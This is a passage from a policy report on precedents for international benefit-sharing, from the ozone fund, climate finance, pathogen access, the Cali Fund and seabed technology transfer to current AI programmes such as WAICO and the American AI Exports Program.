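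The money already spent had little to do with China's decision to join, since donors had paid in only $12.7 million by then. China was responding to what it expected to receive and to rules that gave developing countries half the seats on the committee. The early start may have helped by showing that the fund was real, but the documents are not enough to separate that effect from the effect of the promise of future support.

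### Late payments and loopholes

Donors became less enthusiastic once the fund was running. At the Copenhagen meeting, many delegates complained that contributions were seriously in arrears, and some were alarmed that certain countries would not reaffirm their commitment beyond 1993. One delegation wanted to merge the fund into a broader environmental fund by 1995. The parties settled the matter by committing to another round of payments, with an indicative range of $340–500 million for 1994–96. The Multilateral Fund lists the budget they later adopted for those years as $510 million.

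Paying out the money was slower. Britain committed $13.8 million to the interim fund but expected the money to be drawn down as late as the 1995–96 financial year, according to Hansard (1993), the record of Parliament. In December 1994 the committee was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Zhao and Ortolano cite some specialists who believe that donors slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified. Chinese officials drew a similar conclusion and pushed to phase out the chemicals early, partly for fear that the money would stop. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* complained that India had received just over $10 million towards a phase-out for which it had expected $2 billion.

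The committee also had to correct its funding method. At first it paid for one project at a time, which allowed a country to take money for converting one factory while it built others. In 1996 China asked for money to convert a plant making halons, fire-fighting chemicals that destroy ozone, while it was expanding production elsewhere. From 1998 the fund instead paid China each year for cuts across its whole halon industry, as long as it met that year's target. China had missed its own voluntary goals for 1996, but it met the treaty's freeze on CFCs in 1999.

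Reserving support for members caused a different problem when later amendments extended the treaty to methyl bromide, a pesticide that Chinese farmers used widely. China wanted to test substitutes in its own soils before deciding whether to ratify, but it could not get more money for demonstration projects until it ratified. It had received only two training and research projects. Zhao and Ortolano (2003) called this a dilemma. A small budget for trials, open to countries that have not yet joined, would give up little leverage and help them decide whether they could comply.

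### Climate projects before the Kyoto Protocol

Governments also used an interim arrangement for climate, choosing the Global Environment Facility as the interim body to handle finance under the 1992 UN climate convention. A United Nations paper put the facility's expected new contributions at $2 billion for the three years from July 1994, though this money also served other environmental aims. The facility still finances work under the convention.

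Some rich countries wanted to pay for emission cuts abroad, where they were cheaper, and count them towards their own targets. Many developing countries suspected that this was a way to avoid making cuts at home. In Berlin in 1995, the parties to the UN climate convention compromised on a pilot phase, due for review by the end of the decade, in which governments could approve joint projects but nobody could earn credits. Investors paid for the projects with money that was supposed to be additional to existing aid, and the host government had to agree to each project.

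Because the projects earned no credits, a badly designed one could waste money but could not entitle anyone to emit more. For the same reason, companies had little incentive to invest. The projects did give governments practice in setting baselines, which are estimates of what emissions would have been without a project. Setting baselines proved difficult and expensive, especially for small projects. Very few of the projects were in Africa.

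The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 created the Clean Development Mechanism, which let projects in developing countries earn credits that rich countries could use to meet their targets for 2008–2012. Emission cuts made from 2000 could count, even though the protocol was not yet in force. In Marrakesh in 2001, the parties to the climate convention agreed on a "prompt start" and elected a ten-member board, with a majority from developing countries, to approve methods and register projects. The board registered its first project, a Brazilian scheme to capture landfill gas, in November 2004. The protocol took effect in February 2005, and that December its parties confirmed what the board had done.

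The prompt start saved time, because companies had approved methods and a functioning board by the time the protocol took effect. The quality of the credits was a more serious problem. Suppose a company would have built a wind farm anyway, and the wind farm earns 100,000 credits, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide. If a rich country uses those credits to emit another 100,000 tonnes, total emissions are 100,000 tonnes higher than without the trade. The seller wants as many credits as possible and the buyer wants them cheap, so neither gains from a strict test of whether the project needed the money.

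The best-known failure involved HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories create as waste when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits, which were worth far more than the destruction cost, so factories had a reason to produce more of the gas. The board had approved the method for these projects in 2003, before the protocol was in force, and the projects supplied a large share of the early credits. The board later tightened the method, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

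This failure shows the danger of letting early approvals create lasting rights. Project owners could earn credits for ten years, or for seven years with two possible renewals, so a mistake in the first methods could keep producing bad credits long after people noticed it. The prompt start did not cause the failure by itself, because the same method could have passed under permanent rules.

### Fast-start finance, 2010–2012

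Fast-start finance was a pledge of money without a new fund to manage it. In the Copenhagen Accord of December 2009, rich countries promised developing countries "new and additional" resources approaching $30 billion for 2010–2012, balanced between cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. The conference did not formally adopt the accord, but a year later, in Cancún, the parties took note of the pledge and asked donors to report on it annually.

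Each donor decided how much to give, which projects to support, and whether to use grants or loans. By their own reports, the donors gave more than $30 billion in total, enough to meet their promise. But the parties had never agreed on what "new and additional" meant. It could mean money beyond the previous year's climate aid, or only money on top of the UN's 0.7% aid target. Some donors counted programmes they had announced before Copenhagen, and most of the money was part of their ordinary aid budgets. Adaptation received much less than half of the total.

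The choice of baseline can determine whether any of the aid counts as new. Suppose a donor gave $300 million a year in climate aid before the pledge and $400 million a year during it. Over three years it can report $1.2 billion, but only $300 million of that is new compared with its earlier spending. If it cut health aid by $100 million a year to pay for the increase, recipients as a group got no more aid than before.

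Much of the money presumably paid for useful work, but the pledge did little to build trust. The accord also set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020, but no agreed amount for the years in between. When the fast-start period ended in 2012, recipients did not know how much they would receive in 2013.

### Forest payments in three phases

Deforestation is a major source of greenhouse gases, and many of the countries with the largest tropical forests had no reliable way to measure it. REDD+, a UN framework for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation, therefore proceeds in phases. In the first, called readiness, a country writes a national strategy and trains people. In the second, it carries out policies and demonstration projects. In the third, donors pay for results that the country has measured and others have verified. The parties agreed on the phases in Cancún in 2010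 and completed most of the rules in Warsaw in 2013.

Donors had already begun by 2008, when the World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility opened with one fund to help countries prepare and another to pay them for results. The facility made its first payment for verified results only in 2021, when Mozambique received $6.4 million. Many countries spent most of a decade preparing, and some spent longer.

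Part of the delay was unavoidable. A country needs maps of past forest loss to set a baseline, and a monitoring system to track later changes. It also has to settle who owns the land and the carbon, which can be bitterly disputed where forest communities have no formal title. Agriculture ministries and logging companies may oppose the plan. Donors were also slow to say how much they would pay for results, so finance ministries had little reason to hurry.

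Brazil moved much faster because it had been monitoring the Amazon by satellite since 1988. It opened its Amazon Fund in 2008, with a Norwegian pledge of up to $1 billion that depended on reduced deforestation. The phases therefore work best as descriptions of what a country can do, and an already capable country should be able to skip the first. Readiness grants also need an end point, or a ministry and its consultants can keep producing strategies for years without reaching the stage that was supposed to pay for them.

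### What turned an interim start into a lasting one

Before the interim ozone fund opened, its terms required any unspent money to pass to a permanent fund. In 1992 the parties told the committee to continue under the interim procedures, so staff in Montreal could carry on with the same projects. The Clean Development Mechanism's board also carried over into the permanent system. Fast-start finance had no board or common budget to transfer, and its separate programmes depended on each donor's next decision.

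Regular contributions also helped the ozone fund. Its donors had assigned shares, and they still renegotiate the total every three years. Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund* reported that the parties agreed on $1 billion in 2023, the largest amount so far. Some donors still fell behind on their payments, but the assigned shares showed which ones. Recipients had a say in how the fund spent the money, which gave them a reason to defend it when donors proposed changing its structure.

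The donors also had a continuing reason to pay. CFCs released in India damage the ozone layer over Europe, and chemical companies in rich countries had substitutes to sell. The committee could count the tonnes of CFCs a country stopped using, which is much easier than proving that a wind farm would not otherwise have been built. An AI programme can also count hours of cloud computing or teachers trained, but it would struggle to show that its sharing had reduced a danger to the donor. Pfluger doubts that the Montreal model will work where negotiators lack both clear payments and a credible threat of trade sanctions. AI negotiators have not agreed on any such sanctions.

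An interim programme can also last for bad reasons, as the HFC-23 credits did once factories were making money from them. Its founders should decide at the start which parts carry over automatically and which lapse unless someone renews them. Staff, records and money already promised to recipients could probably carry over. Eligibility rules, risk ratings and methods of measuring success should lapse unless renewed, because early experience is most likely to prove these wrong.

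## Settling the agreement first: pathogens, genetic resources and the deep seabed

The ozone fund could open early because its members had already agreed on limits and on who would pay. Governments dealing with pathogens, genetic resources and deep-sea mining tried to settle the terms before sharing any benefits. A guaranteed share of pandemic vaccines still depends on a detailed annex that they have not finished. Governments also set up a fund for money from genetic data but let companies decide whether to pay. In 1982 they wrote detailed technology-sharing duties into the law of the sea, then set them aside 12 years later, before anyone had used them. A much narrower agreement on influenza has worked better.

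### The influenza framework

Flu viruses change constantly, so scientists need recent samples to track them and make vaccines. Since 1952, laboratories have sent samples to a network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), which selects strains and passes them to manufacturers. For half a century, the countries sending samples asked for little in return.

That changed with H5N1 bird flu. By early 2007 the virus had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample without the country's permission. Indonesia would have had to buy the vaccine at the market price, and in a pandemic it might not have got any, because richer countries had reserved much of the supply. Indonesia stopped sending samples, citing the Convention on Biological Diversity,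 a 1992 treaty that recognises each state's rights over its own genetic resources. It also signed a preliminary deal with the American company Baxter to trade samples for help with vaccines.

American officials and many scientists objected that this endangered everyone, Indonesians included, because nobody outside the country could tell whether the virus was starting to spread easily between people. But under the old system, Indonesia could ask for vaccine only by refusing to take part.

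Four years of negotiation produced the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. A company that wants virus samples from the network signs a standard contract with WHO. Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments. These include donating at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, and licensing their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also make annual payments that together equal half of its running costs, initially about $28 million. WHO spends most of this money on laboratories and preparation in countries that need them.

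The framework is a resolution of WHO's members, not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it. Its legal force comes from the contracts with companies. The payments began in 2012, so poorer countries have received laboratory support without waiting for a pandemic. The manufacturers' promise to supply vaccine is less certain, because there has not yet been a flu pandemic to show whether they would keep it while their own governments were demanding doses.

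The framework covers only flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and its contracts work only if companies need physical samples. That need is shrinking. In 2013 Chinese scientists posted the genetic sequence of a new bird flu, H7N9, and researchers at Novartis and its partners built a vaccine virus from the sequence before a sample reached them.

### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

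No such contracts existed for coronaviruses when COVID-19 arrived. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine, and COVAX, a scheme meant to supply everyone else, delivered late. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and dozens of governments banned flights from the region in response. A few days later WHO's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty.

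Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It does not bind anyone yet, although WHO describes it as legally binding. Negotiators had agreed that participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. They could not agree on how countries would hand over pathogens in return, so they left that to an annex on *pathogen access and benefit sharing*. Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

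Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The ninth round of talks since July 2025 ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement. Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the negotiations, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). More rounds will follow in January, February and March.

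Even if negotiators meet the new date, ratification will take time. The ozone amendment of 1990 needed only 20 ratifications, and getting them took 26 months. If the Pandemic Agreement took as long, it would take effect in mid-2029, more than nine years after COVID-19 began to spread. The delay also holds up parts of the agreement that have little to do with exchanging pathogens, such as commitments on disease prevention and health workers.

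The central dispute is over whether countries must share pathogens before they can be sure of getting anything in return. African countries want access and benefits to carry equal weight. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes their "federated model", in which samples and data would stay with the country or region that supplied them. To see the data, a manufacturer would have to accept the supplier's access terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Some negotiators reply that companies can probably get the sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate answered that being able to find a sequence doesn't mean a company can get it quickly, lawfully and traceably, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they will get in return.

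Negotiators also disagree about which pathogens the system should cover. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but were unwilling to promise vaccines or medicines at that stage. One delegate from a developing country said their side could not accept a duty to share early samples without early benefits. The account favours the developing countries, but the gap it describes is real, because the agreement's 20% share applies only once there is a pandemic emergency.

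Countries have a similar disagreement about when to report a pathogen. Many, most of them developed, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous one. The European Union fears that a government might otherwise keep quiet about a discovery because nobody is ill yet. Others want to assess the risk first, pointing out that scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it poses no immediate threat to people. By September 2026, negotiators had broadly agreed on the steps: assess the pathogen, tell WHO, share it through approved laboratories and databases, and attach an identifier so that others can trace it. They had not agreed on whether any of these steps would be legally required.

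### The Cali Fund

The pandemic negotiators are trying to settle payment before countries give up control of their pathogens, but it is too late to do that for most other genetic data. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a company that wants to collect a plant in Brazil needs permission and may have to share its profits. But researchers have put the genetic sequences of huge numbers of organisms into free public databases, and a company can use them to develop a drug or a face cream without dealing with the country where the organism came from. Makowska-Curran (2026), in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, notes that Brazil, India and Malaysia have extended their national laws to this data but can do little to enforce them at the databases.

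In November 2024 the convention's members created the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025, to collect payments from companies that profit from this data. According to the fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report*, a company should contribute 1% of its profits or 0.1% of its revenue each year if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half of the money is for indigenous peoples and local communities.

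Many African and Latin American governments wanted a binding rule, and draft texts used "will" and "shall", as Dwyer (2025) reports in *Revealed*. The final decision used "should" instead, which left payment voluntary, and invited governments to encourage it through their own laws. According to a policy adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet, no country had passed or was debating such a law by October 2026.

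The fund received its first contribution in 2025, $1,000 from the British company TierraViva AI. By 20 October 2026 it had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The rest came from Prozomix, another British company ($5,000), and E-BIOM of Belgium ($1,085). Two others had pledged a further $3,571. A company with $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit, just large enough to qualify, would owe $50,000 a year under either rate, about seven times what the fund had collected in 20 months.

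Before the launch, British officials asked AstraZeneca and GSK whether they wanted to be among the first contributors, but neither committed. Dwyer estimates that at the suggested rates AstraZeneca might pay $54–88 million a year and GSK $41–46 million.

A 2024 analysis for the convention suggested the fund could raise $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Using accounts from 21,690 eligible companies, Makowska-Curran estimated $3.6 billion a year if all of them paid, or $0.9 billion with realistic voluntary participation. Drug companies would provide half of the lower amount. Companies in information services and AI, which the fund also covers, would provide a quarter of the total if everyone paid but only 11% if payment stayed voluntary. Makowska-Curran warns that voluntary schemes start slowly and that her estimates will overstate revenue in the early years. Even allowing for that, her $0.9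 billion forecast looks very hard to reconcile with $7,085.

Her study also shows that who benefits would still depend on how the fund divided the money it collected. If it paid countries according to where the sequences came from, nearly half would go to a group made up mostly of rich Western countries, whose scientists have deposited a lot of data. African countries would get 6.4%.

Governments reviewed the fund at the biodiversity conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported that they approved all the major negotiating texts. The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and proposed a working group to report to the next conference, in 2028. It also supported a trial of annual certificates for contributors to encourage payment. The fund's committee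 could pay out money before governments agree on a permanent formula, but only once the fund reaches $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

Other funding for nature was easier to raise. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists nearly $2 billion in new funding announced around the conference. More than a quarter of it came through the Global Environment Facility, which governments once chose to handle climate finance temporarily.

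### The plant treaty

A treaty on crop seeds has a payment rule that is formally binding. Governments adopted the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture in 2001 because plant breeders everywhere depend on varieties from other countries. The treaty now has 155 parties. It created a shared system covering 35 groups of crops and 29 kinds of forage plant, and anyone who wants seed from this system signs a standard contract.

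Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body* (2025) describes the contract's two payment options. Under the first, a company pays 0.77% of its sales of any new product that contains material from the system, but only if it restricts others from using that product for research and breeding. Under the second, it pays 0.5% of its sales of all products of the same crop, whether or not they contain that material. Suppose a company uses the system's seed to breed a patented maize and sells $10 million of it a year. Under the first option it owes $77,000 a year, or nothing if it lets other breeders use the maize freely.

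Many companies can legally avoid the charge. In much of the world, breeders protect new varieties under laws that let competitors use them for further breeding, so the breeders don't have to pay. Breeding a variety also takes years, and companies have their own seed collections. In 2025 Spain's delegate, speaking for the European countries, said that only 2% of contributions to the treaty's benefit-sharing fund were mandatory payments from users. The fund still spent $11 million on 28 projects in its latest round, but most of its money has come from governments.

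The parties began trying to fix this in 2013. They held 14 working-group meetings, failed to agree in 2019 and started again in 2022. Industrial countries wanted the system to cover many more crops. Developing countries wanted every user to pay a regular subscription, and wanted payments for genetic sequences as well as seeds. Many industrial countries preferred to keep the option of paying for individual samples, and opposed including sequences because nobody had agreed on how to define them.

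In November 2025 the parties met in Lima. On the last evening the Swiss chair, Alwin Kopše, proposed that they adopt a revised contract at once and settle the payment rates at their next meeting, in 2027. Developing countries would therefore have to accept the contract without knowing the rates. The parties would also commit to finishing the expansion of the crop list by the 2027 meeting, which was what industrial countries wanted most. On sequences, the developing countries' own priority, an advisory group would only explore the options.

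They refused. Delegates had received the text late, in English only, after negotiations behind closed doors. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025) report in *Seed Treaty*, another Third World Network account, that the working group's draft had nearly 146 brackets marking disputed wording and that the chair's version had 42. Switzerland replied that the parties had discussed the package openly for 12 years. The United States said it had no mandate to continue the process unless the meeting adopted the contract. Several countries offered to take note of the text and return to it in 2027, but they could not agree whether they would still be free to change it. Kopše closed the discussion, and the old contract stays in force.

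### Technology transfer in the law of the sea

The seabed negotiators of the 1970s tried to avoid vague promises. Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese cover parts of the deep ocean floor. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters to be the common heritage of mankind. Only a few companies, all from industrial countries, had the equipment to mine it. Developing countries argued that an equal right to the minerals would be useless to a state that could not reach them.

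The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea therefore created an International Seabed Authority with its own mining company, called the Enterprise. A private company that applied for a mining site had to identify an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company also had to promise to sell the Enterprise its mining technology on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. The same duty applied to developing countries that planned to mine a reserved area. The duty lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. If a mining company used a supplier's equipment, it had to get the same promise from the supplier or stop using the equipment.

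Industrial states objected that this forced companies to equip a competitor that governments would help finance. Companies had spent heavily on their technology and did not trust an international body to set a fair price. Some of the equipment was also useful to navies. The convention limited production and allowed a later conference to change the mining rules without every member's consent. In April 1982 the United States voted against the convention, and President Reagan later named the forced transfer of private technology among his reasons for refusing to sign. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

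Meanwhile, metal prices fell, companies put their plans aside, and the expected mining boom never came. By the early 1990s the convention was close to the 60 ratifications it needed, but nearly all of them had come from developing countries, which would have had to pay for an Authority with no mines to regulate. Industrial states also had reasons to compromise. They wanted a widely accepted treaty on navigation and coastal waters, and companies would have found it hard to raise money for a mine that most of the world considered illegal.

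UN officials began informal talks in 1990, and in July 1994 governments adopted an agreement that rewrote the mining rules. It ended the duty to transfer technology, so the Enterprise and developing countries must look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they can't find it, the Authority may ask mining companies and their governments to help. The agreement also gave industrial states more power to block decisions. Germany joined in 1994, and France, Japan and Britain followed within three years. The United States, whose objections shaped the revision most, has still not joined.

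### Who had leverage, and when they lost it

Each group of countries held something the other wanted, but the balance changed during the talks and sometimes before they began.

| Case | What developing countries had | What industrial states or companies had | What changed the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2007–2011 | Samples of new viruses | Vaccines and money | The next pandemic began in North America, so withholding Indonesian samples mattered less |
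| Pandemic annex, since 2025 | Fast access to new pathogens, and votes | Vaccines, tests and money | Suppliers lose control of a pathogen's sequence once it is online |
| Cali Fund, since 2024 | Species and the samples taken from them | Profits from genetic data | Free databases held the data before governments agreed on payment |
| Plant treaty, since 2013 | Crops outside the shared system, and a veto | Money and breeding expertise | Countries had already opened the listed crops before much money arrived |
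| Seabed, 1982–1994 | Most of the votes, and the power to reject mining claims | Mining technology and capital | Mining became unprofitable, then the treaty came close to taking effect without industrial states |

Indonesia had leverage because the network needed new samples for as long as the virus kept changing, so one refusal could disrupt the next vaccine. A country that has put a sequence in a public database can no longer withhold it, and cannot easily tell who has used it. This probably explains much of the difference between the influenza framework and the Cali Fund.

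The 2009 flu pandemic showed that countries can lose leverage to demand vaccines even as the case for sharing them grows stronger. Scientists first identified the virus in Mexico and the United States, and laboratories there shared it at once, so a boycott by other countries would have achieved little. But rich countries then bought most of the vaccine, as Indonesia had predicted. Both events influenced the framework that followed.

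Industrial states can lose leverage too. An offer of vaccines will be worth less to African countries if they build their own factories. In the seabed talks, waiting worked well for the owners of the technology until the early 1990s, when a treaty without them began to look likely. Both sides then had something to lose and reached agreement in four years.

### Why each side refuses

Developing countries refuse weak terms mainly because they give access first and can't easily withdraw it, while the benefits come later and depend on others. Their experience with the plant treaty supports this. Morocco's delegate told the Lima meeting that a poor contract would lock everyone in for years, and Peru's delegate worried that approving the text would end any chance to negotiate it. Countries with their own laws on genetic resources also needed to know how the new contract would affect those laws,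 and officials had little chance of working that out in an evening.

Refusing a deal has drawbacks. The plant treaty keeps the payment rules that have raised little money. If a pandemic other than flu starts before the annex takes effect, poorer countries will have no guaranteed share of the vaccine. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators in November 2026 that they did not need a perfect system, only one that works, is fair and can improve with experience. That is good advice if members can improve the system later, but twelve years of failed attempts to improve the plant treaty give developing countries reason to doubt that they can. Waiting, however, helps only if it leads to better terms, and many countries' bargaining position may get worse as companies rely more on sequences and less on samples.

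Companies have practical objections to binding payments. The Cali Fund's rates apply to a company's whole profit or revenue, so a company that rarely uses genetic data could pay as much as one that depends on it. A company that pays the fund might also be charged again under Brazilian or Indian law. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the drug industry's international federation called the rates "commercially unrealistic" and asked for a guarantee that payments to the fund would replace any national charges. GSK warned that charges based on revenue could slow the development of medicines and suggested subscriptions for database users instead.

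Some of these complaints are reasonable, and a fund could address them with lower rates for light users and a certificate that every member state accepts. The claim about innovation is weaker. A consultancy working for the British government compared three kinds of mandatory payment and found that all would do some harm, but that a levy on profits would do less than a flat fee or a subscription.

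Companies also say they cannot afford to pay when their competitors don't, and Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI made the same point to the news agency AFP. This is an argument for a rule that applies to everyone, but the industry has campaigned against one. Britain's drug industry association insisted that payment stay voluntary and urged the government to discourage other countries from passing their own laws. It also complained that companies had too little incentive to contribute.

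### Where AI differs

In most of these negotiations, developing countries were asked to supply something. With AI, frontier AI states control both the benefits and the most dangerous capabilities, and most low- and middle-income countries would mainly receive. This weakens the case for negotiating low-risk benefits and safety rules as one package. African governments tie access to pathogens to a share of the benefits because they fear giving up the pathogens for nothing. A country that accepts training for its teachers gives up very little, so it needs no such protection. If negotiators made the training wait for limits on frontier models, the training could be held up like the health-worker commitments in the Pandemic Agreement.

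Local data is an exception. Recordings of a language with little written text, or scans from a national hospital system, may be valuable to AI companies much as virus samples are to vaccine makers. A ministry that publishes this data without conditions has nothing left to trade. It may accept that, since open data also helps local developers, but it should decide before publishing. If it wants something in return, such as cheaper access to the finished model, it can attach a contract to each transfer, as the influenza framework does. This will work only if companies cannot collect similar data from the internet.

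Planners should also be careful about relying on companies' goodwill. The Cali Fund had a UN launch, published rates and supportive governments, but it still raised less than the price of a small car. The proposed Windfall Clause on AI profits would at least legally commit the companies that signed it. An AI programme's budget should count only money that a company or government has contracted to pay.

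Compulsory transfer of frontier training methods would probably fail as the seabed clause did, because the states that hold the technology could refuse to join. Such know-how is also among the riskiest things to share. The influenza framework offers a more practical form of obligation, which requires each manufacturer to choose how it will contribute before it receives the virus. An AI company that wanted a country's data or a place in a publicly funded programme could similarly be required to choose between cloud credits, discounted access and technical help.

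## Sharing that has already begun in AI

Governments and companies are already sharing AI without a comprehensive agreement. China has founded an international organisation and pledged training places, the United States is promoting exports of American AI, and the United Nations is trying to raise money for poorer countries. Companies and development bodies have also deployed models in clinics, schools and farm advisory services. So far, the large programmes have reported mostly signatures and pledges, and nearly all the evidence that anyone has benefited comes from a few smaller projects.

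### WAICO and China's training places

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Besides China, the signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*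 (2026).

Far fewer have ratified or accepted the agreement. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said that China was the first to do so. Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's government accepted it later that month. In November the Chinese ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running, so any help that members received in 2026 probably came directly from China, not from WAICO.

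The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, as the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) explains. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's objectives as international cooperation, wider access to AI, and safe, ethical and trustworthy systems. Its main functions include harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together, and supporting open-source software.

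These are normal tasks for a technical body. The RCC's list includes no limits on training, no inspection of developers, and no set amount of help that a member must give or can claim. So although WAICO has safety among its aims, it doesn't exchange benefits for safety obligations, which a comprehensive agreement would do.

Its work on standards could still matter a great deal. If members base their purchasing rules on standards that Chinese equipment already meets, Chinese suppliers will have an advantage even though no member has to buy from them. Standards that let one company's software run on another's hardware would have the opposite effect, because they would make it cheaper for a ministry to change suppliers. A government considering membership should find out who will draft the standards and whether it can decline to adopt them.

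China's own pledges are more concrete. Besides the 5,000 training places for developing countries, President Xi Jinping promised cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. He also promised to promote Mazu, a Chinese AI weather-warning system, in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

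Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year, or an average of fewer than eight for each of about 130 developing countries. Eight well-chosen officials could make a real difference to a small digital ministry but could not staff a national health service's AI projects. The value also depends on what counts as a place, since a two-week seminar and a two-year degree would each count as one. Progress reports would be much more useful if they included the length of each course and where graduates were working a year later.

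Mazu fits the low-risk criteria well, because storm warnings have few harmful uses and people need them whatever happens in treaty talks. After the system is installed, someone still has to get each warning to a fishing village in time and in a language the villagers understand, and they have to trust the warnings even after a few false alarms.

Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South (loosely, developing countries). At the launch, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of a governance initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported all three remarks. They show that WAICO had high-level support at its launch, before it had a record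 to judge.

Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, put the recipients' case for starting early more directly at the same conference. He said that governance should not begin with regulation, because countries first had to be able to seize technological opportunities and take part in the AI economy. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reported the comment and described China as courting the Global South with training, infrastructure and a bid for more influence over the rules.

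### American exports and Pax Silica

The American AI Exports Program began with an order President Trump signed in July 2025. Through the program, the government asks groups of companies to offer foreign buyers "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models, security and applications for fields such as health care and farming. The government can support a package with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order's stated aims are to spread American technology and standards and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

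Most of this is trade, because the buyer pays. The only benefit being shared is the difference between the buyer's terms and market terms. Suppose a government borrows $100 million for a package at 5% interest when a commercial bank would charge 9%. It saves $4 million a year but still owes the $100 million. Counting the whole package as support for a developing country would greatly overstate the help.

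The programme also gives partner countries a limited role. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, companies from outside the United States appear to be ineligible to join the groups that propose packages, although some American firms had recommended including trusted foreign suppliers. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, announced a National Champions Initiative to bring partner countries' companies into the American system. The Commerce Department's guidance for the export programme, published the next month, did not mention the initiative. Whether a country can sell part of a package or only buy one matters considerably if it wants its own AI industry.

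Pax Silica is a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, including minerals, energy, chip manufacturing and data centres. The Atlantic Council counts ten signatories besides the United States: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Each brings something the coalition needs, such as Japan's chip industry, Australia's minerals or Qatar's money. In return, signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI products.

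Of those ten partners, only India is below the World Bank's high-income threshold. At least three members have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds, so some members help fund the coalition's projects as well as benefit from them. That makes Pax Silica mainly alliance and industrial policy. The Atlantic Council recommends changes that would move it closer to benefit sharing, including jointly funded training for workers and a fund to build refineries in countries that mine the minerals. Many of these countries are outside the coalition and export raw materials for others to process.

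Membership appeals to countries that disliked earlier American policy. India, Singapore and the Emirates objected to the AI Diffusion Rule because it implied that they should stay at least a generation behind the frontier. But joining doesn't remove every barrier, since the US chip rule of November 2026 still singles out Singapore. The Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes essential chip-making machines, takes part as a partner but has declined to sign despite repeated American requests.

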